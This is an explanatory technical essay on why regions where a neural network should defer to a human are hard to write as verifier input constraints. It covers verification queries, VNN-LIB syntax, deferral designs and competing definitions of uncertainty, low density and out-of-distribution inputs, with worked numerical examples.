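# Why "the network should defer here" is hard to specify as a region of inputs

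## What a verifier checks, and what it means for a network to defer

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each class. Testing checks the output of f only on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this difference as the reason to want proofs in avionics, driving and medical diagnosis.

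Deferring means passing a case to a human instead of acting on the network's prediction. A hospital might want proof that a diagnostic network will defer on blurred scans, rare diseases and images from a scanner absent from its training data. A verifier can attempt that proof only after someone writes the set of inputs on which the network must defer as constraints on the input numbers. "Rare" and "unfamiliar" depend on how often each kind of input occurs, so they are not constraints of this kind. That frequency is a property of the data distribution and is not contained in the network's weights.

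### The verification query

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the standard problem with a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

The inputs that satisfy P form the input region, and the whole question is a verification query. Three shapes of region cover most practice.

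- A box gives each coordinate its own limits: lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
- A norm ball holds every input within a fixed distance of a centre point c: ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε. In the l-infinity norm each coordinate may move by at most ε, so the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε.
- A polytope is the set of inputs that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. These can tie coordinates together, as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 does, which a box cannot.

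Q usually has the same linear form. For example, "the network predicts class c" means y_c − y_j > 0 for every other class j, which gives nine linear inequalities when there are ten classes.

In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, engineers could write such conditions because each input has a physical meaning. The networks take five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder, including distance, angles and speeds, and score five possible advisories. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, which engineers could express as intervals on the five measurements. Nobody can do the same for a task such as recognising a cat. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them mathematically, so verification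 covers selected properties of a network rather than its full correctness.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that lies in P and violates Q. If it shows that none exists, it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the property is proved. If it finds one, it returns "sat" along with the input. It may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Albarghouthi divides verification methods into constraint-based and abstraction-based. Constraint-based methods encode the network and the query as one system of constraints and solve it, which makes them complete. Abstraction-based methods pass an enclosing set through the network layer by layer and check Q on the set that comes out. The simplest, interval bound propagation, uses a box.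 The final set contains every true output and usually some that the network cannot produce. If the whole set satisfies Q, the property holds. If part of it violates Q, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may occur only among outputs the network cannot produce.

The preference for linear constraints comes from the ReLU, the common activation function max(0, z), which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once each ReLU is fixed to one of these two behaviors, the whole network is a linear function, so if P and Q are also linear, a linear program settles the case exactly. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, which is why tools bound most neurons and split on a few at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that piecewise-linear queries in general have exact solutions, but that practitioners often relax them for speed. With smooth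 activations, exact solutions are not guaranteed even in principle. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that deciding queries over sigmoid and tanh networks is equivalent to deciding the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation, which was an open problem when the paper appeared.

The annual competition shows the current scale of verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and on networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, had 18 queries, over regions that ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18. It proved only 123 of 200 queries on two small vision transformers with at most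 76,000 parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends heavily on the type of layer and the choice of queries.

In practice, a reported proof may be unsound, so anyone judging a certificate needs to know which method produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer, but it can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On those 200 transformer queries, another tool, ACT, reported a proof every time and received full marks. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. SobolBox, also an entrant, reports "unsat" based on sampled outputs, and its developer describes those results as unsound.

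### Four ways to write "defer" as an output condition

Deferral enters the query through Q, and the form of Q depends on how the system decides to defer.

The most direct design gives the network an extra output. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study this as "single-stage" deferral. A classifier with n labels gains one more label for each available expert, and the system follows the highest-scoring label. With one human expert, Q is y_defer − y_j > 0 for each of the n ordinary classes. With several experts, "defer to somebody" means that at least one expert label outscores every class, which is an "or" of linear conditions that verifiers accept.

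A second design leaves the classifier alone and defers when its confidence, the largest class probability it outputs, is at or below a threshold. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw scores (its logits) and divides by their sum, so the condition does not look linear. With two classes it reduces to a linear one. Write z₁ and z₂ for the logits. The probability of class 1 is

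p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

Then p₁ ≤ 0.9 holds when e^−(z₁ − z₂) ≥ 1/9, or equivalently when z₁ − z₂ ≤ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The same argument for class 2 gives z₂ − z₁ ≤ ln 9. Confidence is at most 0.9 exactly when both linear inequalities hold, so Q consists of these two inequalities. For example, the system defers at a logit gap of 2.0, where confidence is 0.88, and acts at a gap of 2.5, where confidence is 0.92.

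With more than two classes, a lead of at most ln 9 ≈ 2.197 for the top logit over the runner-up is no longer equivalent to confidence of at most 0.9. Such a lead still guarantees that confidence is at most 0.9, because the runner-up alone has at least a ninth of the top class's probability. But confidence can also be 0.9 when the lead is larger. With ten classes, the lead can reach ln 81 ≈ 4.39 if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. A specification that limits the lead to 2.197 is therefore safe but stricter than the confidence threshold it stands for.

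In a third design, a separate out-of-distribution detector decides when to defer. It computes a score g(x) for how unlike the training data an input appears, and the system defers when g(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. This is the simplest of the output conditions, a single inequality on one number. The difficulty is that the verifier has to reason through g, which may be a second network or a formula over the classifier's hidden layers.

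The remaining design is a router, the "two-stage" setting of Mao and colleagues. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed. A second function, r, scores each available expert, including the classifier, and sends the case to the highest scorer. Training penalises the router for the expert it picks, and the penalty can include both that expert's errors and the expense of consulting them. Q is r_human − r_j > 0 for every alternative j. The query need not include the classifier, so a proof about the router holds whatever the classifier predicts.

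### Writing the query down

Most verifiers read queries in a shared text format, VNN-LIB, and load the network from a separate file in the ONNX format. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so its author has to negate the property by hand. Take a network with two inputs and three outputs, the last of which means "defer". To prove that it defers throughout a small box, one asks for an input in the box at which an ordinary class ties with or beats the defer output. In the syntax of version 2.0, leaving out the line that states the version:

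```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.4) (<= X[0,0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.1) (<= X[0,1] 0.3)))
(assert (or (<= Y[0,2] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,2] Y[0,1])))
```

"Unsat" here means that the network defers on every point of the box.

VNN-LIB 1.0 could express this query but little else, since it assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026) describes its replacement, and two of the additions are directly relevant to deferral. A query can now declare several networks, so it can include both a classifier and its detector and assert that their inputs are equal. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the two network files first, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. A query can also constrain the values of a hidden layer, which suits a detector that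 reads the classifier's internal activations.

Version 2.0 also requires the author to declare number types. The type `real` in the example lets the verifier treat the network as exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in floating point, so its outputs may differ slightly. A property proved with a thin margin may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

Support for the new features is still uneven. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a version 2.0 file, but only four of the thirteen tools solved any of the 50 queries in `isomorphic_acasxu_2026`, one of the benchmarks available only in version 2.0.

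The language offers addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparison, "and" and "or". It has no exponential, so a confidence threshold must be written as a gap between logits or applied to the output of a softmax layer in the network file. It also has no operator for probability, so an author can bound the coordinates of x but cannot write "x is improbable" unless another network computes a number to represent it.

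### A labelled centre point, and a region without one

Robustness, the property that verifiers check most often, avoids this problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines it as requiring every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input x* to receive the same class as x*. In the usual benchmark, x* is a test image that a person has labelled and the network classifies correctly. The label gives the right answer for x*, and nearby inputs should get the same answer because a change too slight to notice should not turn a 7 into a 1. Because the specification is based on a labelled image, a person can dispute it by looking at the image.

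A deferral query has the form "for all x in P, the network defers", and it doesn't include the reason the network should defer on P. The query is just as well formed if P surrounds a clear, ordinary training image, and a network that defers there passes even though it should have given an answer. A network that defers on every input passes every deferral query. Always giving the same answer doesn't work for robustness queries, since a classifier that always answers "7" fails at the first centre point labelled "1". A deferral specification therefore also needs queries that require the network to act on ordinary inputs, which raises the same problem of specifying which inputs are ordinary.

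Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will encounter in operation the data manifold, and concede that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. They argue that specifications should cover only inputs on the manifold, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour off it. A designer who wants the network to defer on unfamiliar inputs has to reject this argument, since those inputs are off the manifold. The missing definition is then a more serious problem than it is in robustness work, which can approximate the manifold with small balls around training images and lose only coverage. If a deferral specification gets the boundary wrong, it requires the wrong behaviour.

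None of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests whether a network defers. The closest in name is `dist_shift_2023`, which their overview lists under "distribution shift detection", but its queries check whether a digit classifier stays correct on sheared images, which is again a robustness property.

### Every input, or most inputs

Research on learning to defer offers population guarantees, which bound an average or a probability. For example, the results of Mao and colleagues concern the expected deferral loss over pairs (x, y) drawn from a distribution D. A verifier gives a per-input guarantee, which holds for every point in the region, however unlikely, and neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

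Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a year that need a human, and 50 of them fall in a region P. A population guarantee requires the system to defer on at least 99% of such cases. The system can meet this requirement while acting on all 50 cases in P, because deferring on the other 9,950 gives a rate of 99.5%. If a verifier instead proves that the system defers throughout P, all 50 cases reach a human, but the proof doesn't rule out the system acting on all of the other 9,950.

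The two guarantees also respond differently when the distribution of inputs changes. If P comes to hold 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, the first system's deferral rate drops to 80%, and its guarantee no longer applies because it was about the old distribution. The proof over P still holds, and its practical value has grown fortyfold, but that change can't be seen from the proof itself. One has to estimate the value of a proved region by sampling how often inputs land in it.

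Some tools now produce both kinds of result. NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) computes sound enclosures of a network's outputs. For networks too large for that, it offers a mode that samples inputs and returns a probabilistic coverage guarantee. Both modes accept the same specification, so a certificate that includes only the specification and the verdict doesn't show which kind of guarantee it provides.

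## Deciding what "defer here" means, and which distribution each meaning depends on

The verifier takes the region P as given, so the designer must first decide which inputs should go to a human. The literature offers five main answers. Each defines a set of inputs only relative to a probability distribution, and the distribution differs from one answer to the next.

| Meaning of "defer here" | Inputs in the region | What determines the region |
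|---|---|---|
| High label uncertainty | The most probable label has probability below a threshold | The distribution of labels given inputs |
| High model uncertainty | Models that fit the training data disagree by more than a threshold | The training data, the class of models and the prior over them |
| Low density | The probability density is at or below a threshold | The distribution of inputs, and the coordinates |
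| Outside the known classes | The true label is probably missing from the network's list | The mix of known and unknown classes met in use |
| The expert would do better | The network's error rate exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking | The joint distribution of inputs, labels and the expert's answers |

A small example shows how much the last column matters. A blood test returns one number, x. Readings from healthy patients follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance s, written N(−1, s), and readings from sick patients follow N(1, s). Half of all patients are sick. A network takes x as input and either predicts "healthy" or "sick" or defers.

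### High label uncertainty

Label uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of the true label given the input. More training data does not remove it. At x = 0 half the patients are sick, so a classifier given only the reading will be wrong half the time there, however well it is trained.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimal rule for rejecting such cases. Let an error have a loss of 1 and a deferral a loss of c. Acting on the most probable label has an expected loss of 1 − max P(y|x), so deferring has a lower expected loss when max P(y|x) < 1 − c. A threshold of 0.9 therefore means that the loss from a deferral is a tenth of the loss from an error. No other rule with the same error rate defers less often.

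In the blood test, the two bell curves at x have the ratio e^(2x/s), and with equal priors this gives

P(sick | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/s)).

The larger of the two label probabilities is below 0.9 when |2x/s| < ln 9, which means |x| < 1.099s. The deferral region is therefore |x| < 0.549 when s = 0.5 and |x| < 2.197 when s = 2.

A network with a logit gap of 4x is exactly right for s = 0.5. If it defers when its confidence is at most 0.9, a verifier can prove that it defers on the whole box from −0.549 to 0.549, because 4 × 0.549 = 2.196 is just under ln 9. How well that box works as a specification depends on the data.

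- If s = 0.5, the box matches the region to defer, and 25% of patients fall in it.
- If s = 2, the box is too narrow. Chow's rule would send 79% of patients to a human and the box holds only 24%, so the network acts on the other 55%.
- If the labels are free of noise, so that a patient is sick exactly when x is above 0, the region to defer is empty. The proved deferrals are all needless.

The weights, the box and the proof are the same in every case. The distribution of inputs can also be the same in the first and third cases, since the readings can stay the same while only their labels change. A designer therefore couldn't tell which of those two cases applies from any amount of unlabelled data.

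The region also depends on which features the input includes. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce label uncertainty. Suppose the clinic adds a second, independent test with the same two distributions and s = 0.5. The region to defer becomes |x₁ + x₂| < 0.549, a diagonal strip that must be described with a polytope instead of a box. The first test alone gives a patient with x₁ = 0 even odds of being sick, but if x₂ = 1, the two tests together give a probability of 0.98. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call such uncertainty irreducible only relative to a chosen model. For example, a model that tracks a die's motion can predict a roll that is random under a model that ignores it. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which in the standard theory no richer model could predict.

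Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows P(y|x), but a network supplies only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when these probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, reviews later work that also finds that deferring below a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the trained predictor is the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable label under the true P(y|x).

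### High model uncertainty

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the prediction that comes from limited training data. The standard measure uses several models that fit the data, and equals the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For a label with two values, it ranges from 0 (certain) to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 (even odds).

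If two models both give a patient a 0.5 chance of being sick, the average prediction and each separate prediction have entropy 0.693. Model uncertainty is the difference between these entropies, so it is 0. If one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so model uncertainty is 0.637. The designer would have the network defer wherever model uncertainty passes a threshold.

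The result depends on which models the designer compares. In the blood test, x = 10 is far beyond any training reading. If a designer considers only logistic regressions, whose logit gap is a straight line in x, a large training set fixes the slope, so all the fitted lines agree that a patient at 10 is sick. If another designer allows flexible curves that can bend wherever the data don't constrain them, the curves agree near the training data but disagree at 10. So x = 10 is in the second designer's region but not the first's, although both used the same data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis.

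Whether more data can reduce model uncertainty depends on where one can collect the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common definition of model uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, conflicts with the standard measure. Its counterexample has only two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training input is 0, where the labels are coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which a fair coin sets once. Training data at 0 carry no information about J, so the measured model uncertainty at input 1 stays at ln 2 however many samples arrive. A single labelled sample at input 1 removes all of it. A hospital faces the same situation when it adds scans from its old machine, hoping to learn about a new one.

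The prior matters just as much here. In Young's example, the model uncertainty at input 1 equals the entropy of the prior on J. That is 0.693 if the designer gives J even odds, but 0.056 if the designer believes in advance that J is 1 with probability 0.99. With a threshold of 0.1, only the first designer's region contains input 1, and training data from input 0 can't settle the disagreement because it changes neither value.

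Real training data may rarely miss a kind of input entirely, so Young also covers the case where a small fraction η of the samples comes from input 1, with noisy labels. On average, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains as long as the number of samples times η is at most one half. For a condition that appears in one scan in a million, this bound holds for training sets of up to 500,000 scans.

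Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, finds another lasting effect of the prior. Large networks have many settings of the weights that compute the same function, and data cannot distinguish between them, so uncertainty about the weights keeps reflecting the prior. This need not affect a deferral region, because deferral depends on the network's predictions. Young observes that these can be fully settled while this kind of uncertainty persists in the weights.

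According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), a designer must choose a loss function, a learning method and a policy for acquiring data before "reducible uncertainty" has a definite value. The loss comes first because it determines the measure of uncertainty. Squared error gives variance and logarithmic loss gives entropy, so two designers with different losses can rank the same inputs differently.

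Most teams estimate model uncertainty by training several networks separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Young proves that this disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of model uncertainty. When training drives every network to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero while the true model uncertainty stays positive. In his experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat. When the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites related findings that measured model uncertainty can shrink as networks get larger, even when the training data is still limited.

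The estimates also don't reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports a comparison in which estimators of label uncertainty and estimators of model uncertainty did about equally well both at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at predicting disagreement among human annotators. A designer who specifies "high model uncertainty" and computes it with an ensemble may therefore get a region where the labels are noisy.

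### Low density

A designer who cares about novelty can ignore labels and defer wherever inputs are rare. The region is then a density level set, {x : p(x) ≤ λ}, where p is the probability density of the inputs and λ is a threshold.

A rule that defers where density is low and a rule that defers where the label is uncertain can defer on opposite inputs. In the blood test with s = 0.5, a patient with a reading of 10 has about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being healthy, so the label is nearly certain, but the density is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. At x = 0, the two labels are equally likely, but the density is 0.21, not far below its peak of 0.29. Chow's rule therefore defers at 0 and acts at 10, and a density rule does the reverse. Deferring at 10 seems more sensible, because the near-certainty there assumes that the two bell curves still describe patients that far out, and a reading of 10 is more likely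 to come from a broken instrument.

Density is a problematic criterion because it changes when the same input is recorded on a different scale. Suppose x follows an exponential distribution with density e^(−x), as a waiting time might. The density is 0.990 at x = 0.01 and 0.050 at x = 3, so 3 looks like the unusual value. Engineers often record the logarithm, y = ln x, when a quantity spans several orders of magnitude. The density of y is the density of x divided by the local rate of stretching, dy/dx = 1/x, which gives x·e^(−x). That is 0.0099 at x = 0.01 and 0.149 at x = 3, so 0.01 now looks like the unusual value.

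The region where the network should defer depends on whether we use the density of x or of ln x. Suppose it defers wherever the density is below 0.1. With the density of x, it defers when x is above 2.30. With the density of ln x, it defers when x is below 0.11 or above 3.58. A waiting time of 3 therefore counts as unusual only under the density of x, even though the events are the same.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into a general argument. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector's verdict should be the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change preserves all the information about the case. Density rules violate this principle, and the violation can be arbitrarily large. For any continuous score that stays above some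 positive number, one can stretch or squeeze a single coordinate so that the density at every point equals that score. One could therefore choose coordinates in which the density ranks the inputs in almost any order.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that agreeing on standard coordinates, such as ones in which the data follow a standard normal distribution, isn't enough to settle which points are outliers. In two or more dimensions, for any two points there is a continuous, invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. An outlier and an inlier can therefore exchange places while the data still follow a standard normal distribution.

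A second response, that a verification query already fixes the coordinates because it has to refer to the numbers that enter the network, is true but leaves the choice of region dependent on those coordinates. A change of units doesn't invalidate a finished proof. Waiting times above 2.30 are the same cases as logarithms above 0.83, so a proof about one set is a proof about the other. But the density rule used to choose the region would have chosen a different one if the instrument had recorded logarithms. Le Lan and Dinh note that the numbers in an image file come from camera tuning, colour processing and downsampling, which engineers seldom design with anomaly detection in mind. They also construct a set of pixels that are nearly all shades of black, with a few white ones that a viewer would pick out as the anomalies. The white pixels occupy a much smaller volume of colour space, so their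 density equals that of the black ones, and the density rule flags only one shade of dark grey.

### Low density relative to a reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, had already given a definition that avoids the problem. They require the designer to choose a reference distribution µ and call an input anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ, where h is the density of the data relative to µ and ρ is a threshold. In most cases h is the ordinary density of the data divided by the ordinary density of µ. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

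For the waiting times, if µ is uniform between 0 and 10, h is 9.9 at x = 0.01 and 0.50 at x = 3, whether computed in x or in ln x. If µ is instead uniform in ln x between 0.001 and 10, the values are 0.09 and 1.38, so the order reverses again. The order still depends on an arbitrary choice, but the designer must now state that choice as µ, whereas nobody had to defend the choice of units. Steinwart and colleagues stress that µ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly, and that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform µ.

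The definition also has a practical advantage, because it makes finding the region equivalent to an ordinary classification problem in which the real data have one label and samples from µ have the other. With a weight of 1/(1 + ρ) on the data and ρ/(1 + ρ) on the reference samples, the best classifier labels an input "data" exactly where h > ρ. One can therefore compare candidate regions by their classification error on a test set. Steinwart and colleagues know of no way to estimate directly, with guaranteed accuracy, how much a candidate region differs from the true one, and they doubt that one can exist.

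This definition requires someone to guess in advance how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios and acknowledge this drawback; they also cite a concurrent result that no test beats chance when the outlier distribution is unspecified. A careless guess can make the definition useless. If µ is uniform over all pixel values, nearly every sample from it looks like television static, and being able to tell scans from static is little help in judging a scan from a new machine. The classification error is also an average, so a candidate region can score almost perfectly while misclassifying inputs that are rare under both µ and the data distribution, and a per-input proof over that region inherits those mistakes.

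### Outside the known classes

A medical designer may worry more specifically about a disease that is not among the labels the network can give. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which out-of-distribution and in-distribution inputs share no labels. Images of known diseases from a new scanner don't meet this definition, because the scanner changes the inputs but not the set of labels. A designer may well prefer that the network handle these images instead of deferring.

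The region of inputs whose true label is probably new depends on data the designer doesn't have. In the blood test with s = 0.5, suppose 1% of future patients have a third condition. If their readings follow N(4, 0.5), the new condition is the most likely explanation for any reading above 3.15, and the designer should defer there. The training data would be identical if their readings instead followed N(1, 0.5), like those of the sick patients, but then the probability of the new condition would never exceed 2% at any reading, and no region of x would catch it.

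Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most OOD detectors never address this problem. The detectors they criticise use a classifier trained only on known classes. They measure either how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign or how far the input's features (the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer) lie from those of the training data, not the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

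In their experiments, they look for inputs on which these signals disagree with the right answer. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, so chance is 0.5. Many ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show objects from several classes and so have high label uncertainty. Detectors based on uncertainty separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

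The opposite error, confidence on unfamiliar inputs, was also common. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers at thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. On average, the uncertainty-based detectors accepted more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images. On one class of striped textures, they did no better than chance. A language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of examples from two other datasets at the same kind of threshold.

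Feature distance failed for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance to the nearest class centre and allows for the spread of the features, reached an AUROC of 0.537. Restricting the distance to the most useful feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average in larger networks, but finding those directions required the OOD images. The best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

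They also tried the usual remedies. When they used model uncertainty instead of plain confidence, the plausible models converged as the training set grew, and detection got worse. Adding an explicit "other" class helped only with inputs that resembled the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. The same concern applies to the extra defer output described earlier, since the examples used to train it play the same part as the cups and skyscrapers.

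A perfect density model does not solve the problem either. In another of their examples, the known data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data follow N(2, 1). The best detector flags large values of x and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that uses the exact density of the known data flags both tails, including very negative values that the OOD source almost never produces, and reaches only 0.86. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). This is the inverse of Steinwart and colleagues' ratio, with the actual distribution of unfamiliar inputs as the reference.

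The argument is strongest for new classes that resemble the known ones. Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that larger models with broader training help. But they call some of the remaining error irreducible, and estimate it at over 5% even for DINOv2 (2023), the largest model they tested. That estimate comes from a linear classifier trained on features of both known and OOD inputs, so a nonlinear detector could in principle do better.

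*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) later found a similar pattern when it tested detectors on eight collections that each cover a single domain. With the same 95% threshold, a detector built on a separate "teacher" network accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images from unseen classes within the domain. In a hospital, a holiday photograph would similarly be easier to catch than a rare disease on a familiar scanner.

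Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds directly to Li and colleagues and describes the two sets of findings as reinforcing each other. Across 19 test settings, a classifier with access to OOD labels could use the network's responses to separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran also warns about how to interpret poor scores. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of document images, far below chance, but the network had trained on the "unknown" class in that test, so the detector correctly scored it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Anyone who defines a region as "outside the known classes" needs to check whether the supposedly unknown classes appear in the training set.

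### Where the expert would do better

The four meanings so far describe the input or the network and take the human for granted. Deferral is worthwhile only if the human does better, and a rule that reflects this compares two error rates:

defer when P(network wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c,

where c is the cost of asking, in units of one error. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert's error and the cost of asking add up to the same number for every input. Mao describes abstention in the same way, as deferral to a single expert at a constant cost. In the general problem the cost can vary with both the input and the true label.

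Suppose a specialist misreads 5% of cases at every value of x in the blood test, asking the specialist carries a penalty of 0.02, and the network is as accurate as possible for s = 0.5. The network should defer where its own error rate exceeds 7%, which is |x| < 0.647. If the hospital replaces the specialist with one who misreads 20% of cases, the region shrinks to |x| < 0.316. A box drawn correctly for the first specialist is then about twice as wide as it should be, although the patients, labels and network haven't changed.

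The assumption of a constant error rate also requires the expert to have information beyond x. A specialist who sees only x faces the same coin flip at x = 0 as the network does, and cannot be right 95% of the time there. If the network makes the best possible use of x, an expert with no further information never has a lower error rate, and the region is empty for any positive cost. Deferring on ambiguous readings is worthwhile only when the expert can examine the patient, order another test or use a history the network never receives. Where the network falls short of the best possible classifier, for example on a disease that was rare in its training data, an expert who sees the same input may still do better.

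To estimate this region, the designer needs both the expert's answers and the true labels for the relevant kind of input. Hospitals have plenty of both for common cases but few for rare and unfamiliar ones, so the expert's error rate is hardest to estimate on the inputs where a designer is most likely to want a proof of deferral.

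## Drawing the region by hand or learning it from samples

Sometimes a designer can write down the deferral region without estimating a distribution, because engineers have already documented where the network should work. Otherwise the designer has to infer the region from samples, and several theorems limit what samples can establish.

### Regions drawn from documented ranges

Drawing the region by hand works for networks with a few physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. These cover distances up to 60,760 feet, own speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, and all angles. Suppose a designer wants a network with these inputs to hand over to the pilot whenever a measurement is out of range. The region to defer on has four pieces: distance above 60,760, own speed below 100, own speed above 1,200, and intruder speed above 1,200. Each piece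 becomes a box once the designer sets the largest value each sensor can report as an upper limit, so four verification queries cover the whole region.

Engineers of automated vehicles write down similar limits as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds below 60 km/h. The vehicle measures its own speed, so engineers can write that limit directly as a constraint. But a camera-based network receives pixels, and nobody knows how to write "dry road" as inequalities on pixels. People can still use the operational design domain to decide when to run the system, but it doesn't define an input region for a verifier to check.

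Ordinary code can also check whether an input falls in a region defined by a few inequalities. For example, four comparisons run before the collision-avoidance network would send every out-of-range measurement to the pilot, whatever the network's weights. A proof about the network is therefore least necessary when the region is easiest to write.

### Boxes, balls and where the data lie

Separate ranges for each input also fail to exclude implausible combinations. Suppose two thermometers sit on the same machine. After rescaling, each reading has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.99. A designer who allows three standard deviations per reading gets a box from −3 to 3 on each axis. The box contains the point (2, −2), where one thermometer reads two standard deviations above its mean and the other two below, which suggests a fault.

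The difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so its standard deviation is 0.141. At (2, −2) the difference is 4, about 28 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance from the centre is also about 28 at (2, −2), but only 2.0 at (2, 2).

A polytope can fix this example. Adding the constraint −0.42 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.42 removes 86% of the box's area and less than 0.3% of the readings. This fix gets harder with more inputs, since 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs to check. Checking every pair may still not be enough. If two independent readings are each 1 or −1 and a third always equals their product, every pair looks unrelated, yet four of the eight combinations never occur.

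Boxes also contain much more space than balls in high dimensions. The fraction of a box that its largest inscribed ball fills is

π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where d is the number of inputs and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The ball fills 79% of the box in 2 dimensions, 0.25% in 10, and about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ in 100. The rest of the box lies towards its corners, which in 100 dimensions are ten times as far from the centre as the faces.

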